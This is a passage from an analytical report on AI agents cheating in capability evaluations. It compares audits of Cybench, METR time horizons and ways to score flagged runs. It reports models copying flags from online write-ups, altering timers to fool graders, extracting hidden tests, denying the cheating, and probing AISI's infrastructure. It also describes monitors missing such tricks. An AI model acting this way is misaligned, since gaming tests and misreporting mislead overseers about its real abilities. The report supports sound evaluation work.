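The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the definitions and benchmarks differ. They are also likely too high for the false passes that evaluators most need to find. METR collected its 103 cases by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and using other models to find suspicious runs, so its dataset omits any cheating that all three methods missed. Mohl and colleagues let their human graders see the scanners' output on the final test, which may have increased agreement. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the scanner's output from graders and reading a sample of unflagged runs to find out what the scanner missed.

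Monitors also miss obvious cheating. In one MALT run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program altered the clock so that the grader would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and reported that the agent had not tampered with any timers. Monitors seem to be less accurate on long runs. In *RH-Detect*, the four strongest monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and a similar dataset of long tool-using runs than on four other sources.

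### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

In July 2026 AISI published a study of cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's monitor reads the reasoning and actions of a whole run and labels both the run and individual actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified by hand. Every model attempted to cheat unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, most of which may have failed, so they don't estimate *f*, the undeserved passes.

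AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may really have misunderstood the rules. METR had seen similarly mixed answers from OpenAI's o3. When asked whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, but on some other tasks it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. A model's denial is very weak evidence that a pass is clean, although an admission is worth following up.

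The models' visible reasoning was not much better. Many runs contained no reasoning about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 chooses how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before the action that AISI classed as cheating. In other runs, a model's reasoning raised the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors reading the reasoning of models trained on flawed rewards often failed to identify the cheating.

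Reviewers often don't need to see the model's reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from its monitors, the monitors detected reward hacking about as well, probably because the cheating also appears in the code and commands. This result is tentative because only a few of the cheating runs had visible reasoning to hide.

Cheating rates also change quickly. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But METR warns that if developers penalise models whenever a monitor catches them, the models may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. A fall in detected cheating could then be partly due to audits missing more of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems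 possible to monitor are weakening.

### What AISI's assurance can establish

AISI states in the July study that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure cheating hasn't inflated the results. To the best of its knowledge, those results contain no undetected cheating.

This is more than most evaluators offer. It means people looked for cheating in every published evaluation and left none that they know of in the scores. Manual review may also work unusually well on AISI's tasks. The model has to submit a flag, and a reader can trace the flag to where the model found it, whereas a patch that passes some tests leaves no such trail.

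But nobody knows how many false passes the reviewers missed. A review that catches 95% of false passes and one that catches 40% could be reported in the same words. AISI doesn't give this percentage, the audit sensitivity, for its manual review. Its test of the monitor doesn't provide it either, because the test used only cases that people had already found. A trick that both the reviewers and the monitor overlook would appear in neither the test nor the results. AISI could measure its reviewers' sensitivity by adding runs with known but well-hidden cheating to their queue. It would also help to know whether the reviewers read every successful run or only a sample.

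The statement also covers only cheating, which AISI defines as an action that is out of scope or against the rules. False passes can occur without cheating, so even a perfect search for it would not show that *f* is zero. AISI expects its current methods to become less effective as models improve.

### False passes that leave no visible trace

Solutions recalled from training often leave no trace in the transcript. On CVE-Bench, recall of the key was detected only because the model wrote that it knew the key. HackDetect flagged none of the three memorised Frontier Science answers, and the researchers treated such cases as out of scope.

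Lucky guesses are similar. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers, and Mohl and colleagues found that some models guessed answers from what papers usually contain, such as a p-value of "<0.05". If the model doesn't mention that it is guessing, a reader can still notice that it never ran the analysis. On a multiple-choice question, there may be no analysis to look for, so the reader may see only a correct answer.

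A transcript can show honest work even when the grader is at fault, for example when a lax test passes an incomplete patch. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their scanners can't detect flaws that don't appear in the transcript, including scoring errors.

In other cases the evidence is in the transcript, but only someone who knows how the benchmark works would recognise it. Shao and colleagues constructed three examples. In the first, an agent had to work out from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data happened to list causes before effects, and an agent that used this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 with code that looked like an ordinary method. In the second, a speed test used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measurement, so an agent could store its results during the warm-up and look them up during the measurement. In the third, an agent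 tried about 200,000 starting values for a random-number generator until it found the one the test was using, and could then choose the best option every time without opening a private file. To catch these, a reviewer needs the code that generates and grades the tasks as well as the intended solution.

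## Three audits of the same cybersecurity benchmark

Three teams have audited runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and they put the rate of successful cheating at 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%. A Cybench score corrected for false passes would be very different depending on which audit's rate was used.

### The benchmark

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In one task, the agent receives the source code of a website that asks for one-time passwords. The code reveals a username and password, and a bug in how it compares values lets an attacker skip the one-time password. The agent's copy of the code contains a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the running server to get the real one.

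Zhang and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by the time the first human team needed to solve it in the competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

Every task comes with a solution script, which the developers run automatically to confirm that the task is solvable. An agent is also very unlikely to produce a flag by accident. But comparing flags doesn't show how the agent obtained one. Competition organisers and players have published write-ups of many tasks, and some include the flag. The original grader passes the agent as soon as the flag appears in the output of any of the agent's commands, so displaying a write-up that includes the flag would be enough.

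This made little difference at first. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a web search tool and three attempts per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task than it did without the tool, and GPT-4o solved one fewer.

### The three rates

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that CAISI reviewed its old logs and found that cheating produced the solution in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs. CAISI identified four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the agent had found a flag or walkthrough online. Four cases at 0.3% imply roughly 1,300 logs.

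Meerkat, a study that Stein, Brown and colleagues published in April 2026, found 16 cases among 464 successful Cybench runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and reports a much higher rate of its own, 78 of 210 passes. Its four authors all work for the security company Dreadnode. The paper doesn't describe Meerkat's tools, prompts or detection method, so the table leaves those cells empty.

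| | CAISI | Stein, Brown and colleagues | Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Models | At least 11, including o3 and GPT-5 | Four caught cheating | 22 from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Tasks | 40 | – | 23 |
| Tools | Command line and Python, with internet access | – | The same, plus tools for searching the web and fetching pages |
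| Instructions about cheating | Not given | – | None |
| What counts | A pass that came from a flag or walkthrough found online | A pass that came from a public write-up or from overwriting tests | A pass in a run with any search for a solution, or any attempt to read the flag in the agent's own sandbox |
| Detection | Transcript review tool built on a language model, then human checks of the successful cases | – | Model judge, pattern search, reconciliation, human review |
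| Cases | 4 of about 1,300 runs | 16 of 464 passes | 78 of 210 passes |
| Rate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |

### How Dreadnode audited its runs

Kouremetis and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each task, with a limit of 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, under each of three conditions. The baseline had no instruction about cheating, and the other two used different prompts that forbade it. They describe the 23 tasks as medium-difficulty, although the set includes Robust CBC, which took the first human team almost 25 hours.

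The audit had four stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and classified every tool call. It looked for web searches for a published solution and for attempts to read the flag or the grading files in the agent's own sandbox. It was told to ignore research on general techniques and commands that read the flag on the target server, because reading the flag there is how an agent is supposed to win.

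The team didn't measure this judge's accuracy beforehand. They relied on a forthcoming paper, co-written by Kouremetis and Dawson, about a similar judge, and then read several hundred transcripts themselves. The judge did well on short transcripts but overlooked signs of cheating in those longer than 100 messages. For example, it missed cases where the agent searched the whole disk for flag files at around step 200. Since the transcripts averaged about 111 messages, many must have been long enough for the judge to overlook cheating.

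The second stage was therefore a program that searched every transcript for suspicious text, such as the name of a competition in a search query, the word "writeup", or a command that reads a flag file. It flagged every match, innocent or not. If the judge and the program agreed, the verdict stood. In the third stage, the judge reviewed in context any action that only the program had flagged. In the fourth, a person settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the verdicts in which the judge had only moderate confidence.

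The pattern search probably recovered most of the missed lookups, because a query for a solution usually names the competition or asks for a write-up. But if the judge and the pattern search both missed something, a person was unlikely to see it. Kouremetis and colleagues give no error rates for the whole pipeline. The judge, Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the 22 models tested, and the audit found cheating attempts in 17.4% of its baseline runs, about half the average. A judge from another developer would have removed any doubt about favouritism.

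The pipeline also had no category for solutions recalled from training, although all 23 tasks were public by 2024. Some of the passes counted as clean may therefore have relied on recalled solutions.

### What the baseline runs showed

The models passed 210 of the 506 baseline runs (41.5%), but only 132 runs (26.1%) were clean passes. Every model except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no runs, attempted to cheat at least once.

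Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but GPT-5.5 had 15 clean passes and Opus 4.8 had 8. GPT-5.4 passed 10 tasks, 2 of them cleanly.

In one run, Opus 4.8 spent about 37 messages reverse-engineering a program that hides its logic in system signals. It then remarked that this was a known competition task and searched for it by name. It downloaded the organisers' repository of write-ups and found the flag in the solution script. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried for more than 200 messages to get past a filter in front of a web server. It then read in a write-up that an extra slash in the address would bypass the filter, and finished the task itself.

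Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the two rates to cheating. Their results by task suggest that lookups mattered a lot on some tasks and perhaps not much on others. On five tasks, no model had a clean pass. Agents attempted to cheat in 81 of the 110 runs on those tasks. They passed 40 of those 81 runs and failed all 29 of the others. On the other 18 tasks, agents passed 44% of the runs in which they attempted to cheat and 43% of the rest. The lookups may still have helped there, because agents often searched only after getting stuck. But some of the flagged passes were surely within the model's ability. When the prompt forbade cheating, the average clean-pass rate rose to between 34% and 36%. The 15 points are therefore an upper limit on what the flagged passes added to *f*, the undeserved passes.

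### Where a hundredfold difference could come from

Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes and CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, so the ratio between them, about 124, does not compare like with like. Dreadnode's 78 cases are 15.4% of all 506 baseline runs, which is about 50 times CAISI's rate. Meerkat's 3.4% is also a share of passes, so it can be compared directly with Dreadnode's 37.1%, which is about eleven times as high.

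Kouremetis and colleagues say their rates are higher partly because they also counted failed attempts. That applies to their finding that agents attempted to cheat in 33.0% of baseline runs, but it can't explain the 37.1%, which includes only passes. CAISI also saw many more attempts than successes. Every model in its logs tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Dreadnode's judge didn't count guessing as cheating.

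The definition of a cheated pass probably explains more. Dreadnode told its judge to treat the search query as the violation, even if it returned nothing. CAISI and Meerkat counted only cases in which the agent got its solution by cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues don't report how many of the 78 passes would meet that standard. As a rough test, counting only the 40 passes on the five tasks that no model solved cleanly gives a rate of 19% of passes, or 8% of runs, which is still more than 25 times CAISI's rate.

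Missed cases can't account for much of the rest, because CAISI's review would have had to miss about 98% of successful cheating for the true rate to reach 15.4%.

That leaves the models, tools, instructions and tasks, all of which differed between CAISI's runs and Dreadnode's.

The only models that CAISI caught cheating, o3 and GPT-5, were among the newest and most capable in its logs, and the runs by older models lowered the rate. Almost all of Dreadnode's models are newer still. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model named in both audits. Neither caught it cheating successfully, but we can learn little from this because it passed nothing in Dreadnode's baseline.

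CAISI's agents had to reach the web through the command line or Python, while Dreadnode's had a search tool ready to use. *CTFusion* (2026) reports a test of web access on another set of capture-the-flag tasks. An agent with web access solved 24.07% of them, while the original version solved 12.59%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, 63 to copy a flag and 8 to search for a write-up. One software package gave agents every flag in the benchmark. Some of the gain may still have come from legitimate use of the web.

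Instructions and tasks could also affect how often a model attempts to cheat. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat on 13 of 23 tasks (56.5%) in Dreadnode's baseline, but in only 14.1% of runs in AISI's evaluations, according to The Decoder. Both figures include failed attempts, so the fourfold difference isn't explained by the model or by how failures were counted. AISI gives each task a defined scope and rules, which Dreadnode's baseline lacked, but the two evaluations also used different tasks and monitors.

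We can't tell from the published figures how much of the remaining difference each cause explains. Dreadnode could measure the effect of its definition from its existing transcripts by separately counting the passes in which the agent searched for a solution, those in which it opened one, and those in which it used one. Separating the other causes would require rerunning the same models and changing one thing at a time.

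### Objections to the 37.1%

Dreadnode gave agents a search tool and, in the baseline, didn't forbid them to look up solutions. Calling the result cheating is therefore harsh, since a human tester would also search for what others had found. But an agent that copies a flag from a write-up hasn't shown that it can find one itself, whether or not it broke a rule.

The objection does limit the 37.1% figure to scores from tests with internet access. Of the 167 baseline runs with a cheating attempt, 161 involved the web, so an evaluator who blocks internet access removes nearly all of these routes to cheating.

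It is also somewhat unclear what the baseline prompt contained. The paper describes it as having no instruction about cheating, but *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a shorter post on Dreadnode's website, describes a "neutral, non-biased mention of cheating or restrictions". The full prompt would show which description is right.

Each model attempted each task once per condition. To estimate the effect of chance, Kouremetis and colleagues looked at pairs of runs from different conditions in which no cheating occurred. The outcome differed in 18.9% of the pairs. They conclude that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23, and that readers shouldn't interpret smaller differences between models. This variation is a problem for many comparisons between individual models, but much less so for the overall rate. If we treat the 210 passes as independent, the 95%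 interval around 37.1% runs from about 31% to 44%.

Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the platform on which it ran the tests and benefits if customers stop trusting raw benchmark scores. In places, its post goes further than the paper. For example, the post reports that anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four models, while the paper treats such increases as indistinguishable from noise. On the other hand, the paper's results by model and by task add up to the same totals.

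### What developers disclose about their cyber scores

Kouremetis and colleagues also read the system cards or technical reports of all seven developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI evaluate cybersecurity, but none reported auditing those results for cheating. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench and called the benchmark saturated. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded cheated trials from its software engineering scores but described no such check for cybersecurity.

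Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on the model. Any undeserved pass would inflate this score, since there are no missed tasks to offset it. But a perfect score doesn't show that any passes were undeserved. If the agents had no internet access, for example, they couldn't have looked up write-ups of the tasks.

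The September 2026 system cards for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Dreadnode's study, are better in some respects. Neither uses Cybench, but both report results on ExploitGym, in which an agent must turn one of 869 known software flaws into a working attack. When an agent captures the flag, an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw, so Dreadnode's criticism doesn't apply to this test.

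The check has gaps, though. Neither developer reports how many passes the judge rejected or what share of false passes it catches. Anthropic used the model under test as its own judge. A judge that checks only which flaw the agent used might also accept an attack copied from a public write-up of the intended flaw. OpenAI's judge also looks for shortcuts. OpenAI kept the environment offline too, which stops the agent from looking up a write-up but not from remembering one from training.

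The developers' other tests vary more. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, OpenAI decided that the public grader couldn't reliably identify the cause of a crash, so it added an agent that reads the transcript. OpenAI also warned that memorised flaws may have inflated its model's perfect score on ExploitBench, and built a version of that test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

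For Anthropic's ExploitBench results, graders repeat each attack under several random memory layouts, so an attack with a hard-coded leaked address fails. Anthropic doesn't discuss memorisation in its account of that test. It also doesn't describe a cheating audit for its Firefox test, in which Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials.

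## How to score a run that the audit flags

After an audit flags a pass, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. In Dreadnode's Cybench baseline, for example, GPT-5.4's score is 43% if its flagged passes count and 9% if they don't. An evaluator can count flagged passes as successes or failures, discard them, or close the loophole and rerun the tasks.

### How each treatment biases the score

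Let *c* be the share of all tasks that have a flagged pass. Then *c* = *a* + *b*, where *a* is the share the model could have passed legitimately and *b* is the share beyond its ability. Assume for now that every flag is correct. The raw score is *p* = *θ* − *u* + *f*, as before, and *b* is the part of *f* that the audit caught.

**Counting flagged passes as successes** leaves the score at *p* and its error at *f* − *u*, as if nobody had done an audit.

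**Counting them as failures** lowers the score to *p* − *c*. This takes *b* out of *f*, but it also adds *a* to *u*, because the model now gets no credit for tasks it could have done. The error becomes

(*f* − *b*) − (*u* + *a*)

If the audit caught every undeserved pass, *b* equals *f* and the error is −(*u* + *a*), which can't be positive. The score is then a lower bound, though it may be a very loose one if the model often cheated on tasks it could have solved. A mistaken flag also adds to *u*, so the bound is looser but still valid.

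**Discarding the flagged runs** gives (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which amounts to assuming that the model would have passed the flagged tasks at the same rate as the others. The result lies between *p* − *c* and *p*. If the flagged tasks are harder for the model than the rest, removing them leaves an easier test, and the score can exceed *θ* even when it contains no undeserved passes. This is the more likely case, since agents tend to take shortcuts when a task is hard. The score may still be a valid lower bound for the remaining tasks, but the evaluator set out to measure the whole set.

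**Closing the loophole and rerunning** gives a score of *p* − *c* + *r*, where *r* is the share of tasks that had a flagged pass and that the model now passes legitimately. If the audit and the repair are both perfect, the error is −(*u* + *a* − *r*). Since *r* can't exceed *a*, the score is also a lower bound, and it is at least as tight as the one from counting flagged passes as failures.

Suppose a model can do 50 of 100 tasks. Of those 50, it passes 44 without shortcuts, passes 4 with shortcuts and fails 2. It also uses shortcuts to pass 16 tasks beyond its ability, and the audit flags all 20 shortcut passes.

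| Treatment | Score | Error in points | Cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 64% | +14 | 16 undeserved passes, less 2 misses |
| Count as failures | 44% | −6 | 4 solvable tasks join the 2 misses |
| Discard | 55% (44 of 80) | +5 | Most of the discarded tasks were beyond the model |
| Rerun, with 3 of the 20 now passed | 47% | −3 | 1 solvable task joins the 2 misses |

A rerun costs more than rescoring, and the repair may remove legitimate help, as cutting off internet access does. The new runs need an audit too, because the agent may find another shortcut. The evaluator also has to accept the new result whatever it is, since keeping the better of several attempts would give the flagged tasks extra chances. Rerunning failed cheating attempts makes sense as well. Dreadnode's baseline had 89 of these, and some of those agents might have solved the task if they hadn't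 spent their time looking for a write-up.

### Why the choice matters more for a time horizon

With a pass rate, rescoring 4% of the runs moves the result by at most four points. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, can move much further. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays human experts to attempt most of its tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length in human time. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If *L* is the human time and *H* the horizon, the curve has the form

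P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

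Suppose an agent passes 80% of four-hour tasks and 40% of sixteen-hour tasks. A curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 12 hours. If counting flagged runs as successes raises the pass rate on the sixteen-hour tasks to 70%, the crossing moves to about 141 hours. The agent now passes more than half of even the longest tasks, so the evaluator has to extrapolate well past the data to estimate the crossing.

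Counting cheating runs as failures has a modest effect on the score when cheating is rare and the model still fails many long tasks. In METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval from ten hours to six. Without the human review, METR might also have counted as failures up to 13 runs that its reviewers cleared.

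In that evaluation, METR mainly wanted to know whether the model could be dangerous, so a score that was too low would be the worse mistake. It therefore also calculated the horizon with the cheating runs counted as successes and seven tasks that looked faulty removed. This gave about 5 hours 15 minutes (2 to 17.4 hours), which METR still considered far from concerning. Counting flagged runs as failures is cautious when the goal is to show that a model has an ability, but it is wrong for ruling the ability out. Even the higher figure isn't a strict upper bound, because it doesn't correct for weak elicitation.

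Cheating on long tasks has since become common enough to matter for most strong models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, puts it at 16% or more of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours. If a model cheated at that rate and appeared to pass half of these tasks, its success rate would drop to at most 42% once METR counted cheating as failure. These tasks also largely determine a strong model's horizon.

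### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that scaffold prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

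| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Other known sources of error are much smaller. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) said its error bars are usually a factor of about 2 in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times and found that if they were systematically off by as much as the spread between people, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way.

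METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and each has its own problem.

The 270-hour figure is far outside the range the tasks cover. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The figure also depends on crediting the model with the full human time for each task it cheated on. A model that extracts the answer to a twelve-hour task from a hidden file hasn't done twelve hours of work, and a person might have found the file in ten minutes.

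Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. That is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. The general problem with discarding is that the model's own behaviour determines which tasks stay in the test.

The 11.3-hour figure has the best claim to be a lower bound, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating, and METR stresses that the result is sensitive to both detection and scoring. Any cheating METR missed still counts as success. But the figure may also be much too low, because the model gets no credit for long tasks it cheated on but could have solved honestly. The interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only chance variation, not either of these errors.

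A wide interval alone would not have been unusual. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. That model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left too few failures to fix an upper end. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts GPT-5.6's 11.3 hours roughly on a par with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had estimated at least 16 hours. This ranking holds only if the cheating counts as failure.

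METR therefore judged the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It didn't expect the model to fully automate AI research or to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

This judgement seems reasonable, but it is a different kind of argument from a measured lower bound, because the trend describes earlier models and can't show whether this one departs from it. A model that cheats this often on METR's tasks may also have cheated on the other benchmarks, but that would have inflated its scores there and so would strengthen the case that it is not exceptional. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports changing none of its conclusions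 as a result.

METR's post gives no results from a rerun with the loopholes closed. Rerunning the long tasks would have shown how many the model could solve honestly, which is where the three published figures differ. Adding more long tasks would also help, because discarding a few would then weaken the estimate less. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Even with these additions, an evaluator would still have to decide how to score the cheating.

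### How many flagged passes could have been honest

Dreadnode's Cybench study comes close to a rerun. Kouremetis and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with two prompts that forbade cheating. The "standard" prompt told the model to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the flag or the solution. The "severe" prompt warned that the evaluators were monitoring the run, listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure even for a correct flag. The web tools and the sandbox stayed the same, so the models could still use the loopholes.

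The share of runs with a cheating attempt fell from 33.0% in the baseline to 18.6% with the standard prompt and 8.5% with the severe one. Clean passes rose from 26.1% of runs to 36.0% and 34.4%, respectively. The baseline's raw pass rate was 41.5%, so counting flagged passes as failures lowered its score by 15.4 points. The increase in clean passes made up 9.9 of those points with the standard prompt and 8.3 with the severe one.

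These averages don't cover quite the same models. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded Grok 4.20 from the standard condition because it ended most of its runs almost immediately. Leaving it out of all three gives a fairer comparison, with 21 models and 483 runs per condition.

| Prompt | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 130 (26.9%) | 75 | 205 (42.4%) |
| Standard | 174 (36.0%) | 30 | 204 (42.2%) |
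| Severe | 173 (35.8%) | 8 | 181 (37.5%) |

The baseline had 75 flagged passes. Clean passes rose by 44 with the standard prompt and by 43 with the severe one, so by this estimate the models could have earned just under 60% of the flagged passes honestly.

Some of the rise could be chance. Between runs without cheating, 18.9% of outcomes changed. At that rate, about 91 of the 483 pairs would change. If each change is independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the net change has a standard deviation of √91, or about 9.5 passes, and a 95% range of about 19 either way. The rise of 43 or 44 is well outside that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the share of flagged passes the models could have earned honestly might be anywhere from about a third to five-sixths.

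The estimate is also weak because the extra clean passes may not be on the same tasks as the flagged ones. Some may come from tasks where the agent had tried to cheat and failed. Dreadnode could check whether each flagged pass was followed by a clean pass from the same model on the same task. Some of the new clean passes may also come from solutions the model remembered, which the audit didn't look for. On the other hand, the models still cheated in some runs, and they might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

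Counting flagged passes as failures can greatly understate what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes on the 23 tasks in the baseline, but with the standard prompt it passed 20, all cleanly. The score of 8 was a valid lower bound, but it missed at least 12 tasks that the model could pass without detected cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, may have needed the write-ups. It passed 14 tasks in the baseline, 4 of them flagged, and 10 with the standard prompt, 9 of them clean. However, chance alone can move one model's result by about four tasks.

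Total passes were 23 lower with the severe prompt than with the standard one, almost entirely because there were fewer flagged passes. But Opus 4.8's clean passes also fell from 20 to 14, which is more than the stated noise. The threat of automatic failure may have made it avoid legitimate steps, in which case the prompt reduced *f* but added to *u*. With the severe prompt, seven models also began cheating in a way they never had in the baseline, by searching their own sandbox for the answer.

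The score would have been very different depending on which runs Dreadnode discarded. Excluding only the 78 flagged passes gives a baseline score of 132 of 428, or 30.8%, across all 22 models. Excluding all 167 runs that contained a cheating attempt, including failed runs, gives 132 of 339, or 38.9%. The clean-pass rates from the two later conditions lie between these figures.

An evaluator can't assume the 60% applies to another benchmark. When others blocked leaked solutions on SWE-bench Pro and BrowseComp, the models still passed about two-thirds to three-quarters of the tasks they had passed using a leak. In HackDetect's paired comparisons, the shortcut accounted for about half of the score or more. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite *CTFusion*, a test on other hacking puzzles, in which an instruction not to cheat cut the pass rate by a relative 29%. In their own study, the standard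 prompt left the total almost unchanged.

### When the cheating is itself a dangerous ability

Counting a flagged run as a failure can seem wrong when the model has broken into something. A model that finds a flaw in the test software, writes an exploit for it and extracts the answer has shown real skill, possibly a more worrying skill than the one the task was meant to measure. A real attacker wouldn't care whether the method was in scope. In the misconfigured evaluation described earlier, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's infrastructure. Recording that run only as a failed puzzle would leave out this attempt, which is the most important thing about the run.

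A run that succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the task should be recorded as evidence that the model can exploit that flaw, not that it can do the twelve hours of software engineering the task called for. Adding the run to the pass rate would mix the two abilities in one number, and nobody could then tell how much of either the model has. The human times in a time horizon don't separate them, because they measure how long the intended solution takes, not how difficult the exploit is.

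The distinction is less obvious in cybersecurity, where the task itself is to hack. Under AISI's rules, an attack on the target counts towards the score, but an attack on the surrounding system is cheating. Both are hacking, but the evaluator chose the target for its difficulty, while the surrounding system might be well protected or have a trivial flaw. Many flagged runs also show no hacking skill. In Dreadnode's baseline, almost all the cheating involved searching the web, which would not help an attacker whose target has no published solution.

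METR treats GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating mainly as evidence about what the model tends to do, alongside incidents that OpenAI had shared. Transformer reports similar evidence from OpenAI's own tests. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. This behavior is a reason to supervise the model more closely, whatever its time horizon turns out to be.

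Evaluators who want to know how well a model can break out of a test can set that as a separate task, with its own rules and grader. METR did something similar for its 2026 risk report on the major AI companies. One of its open-ended challenges asked agents to hack METR's own infrastructure, so breaking in was the intended solution.

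## Asking experts whether a pass means what it seems to mean

If an audit finds no cheating, leaks or grading errors in a test, the score is a lower bound on the share of those tasks that the model can do. But capability thresholds are about real-world abilities, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus. If the test tasks are cleaner, narrower or easier to check than that work, the score can still overstate the model's ability to do it.

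Let *w* be the model's success rate at the real work. The identity from the first section then extends to

*p* − *w* = (*f* − *u*) + (*θ* − *w*)

The earlier audits deal with the first bracket. The second bracket is the realism gap, the difference between how well the model can do the tasks and how well it can do the actual work. If a model can do 70% of the tasks but only 40% of the work, and weak elicitation lowers its score by 5 points, it scores 65%. That score is a valid lower bound on its ability to do the tasks, but it overstates its ability to do the work by 25 points. Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a task establishes a capability, but their argument covers only the capability the task requires.

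A proxy score and the threshold it informs sometimes have different units. OpenAI's virology proxy counts correct answers, while its threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice. Evaluators need experts, and eventually experiments, to connect the two.

### From the threshold to the task

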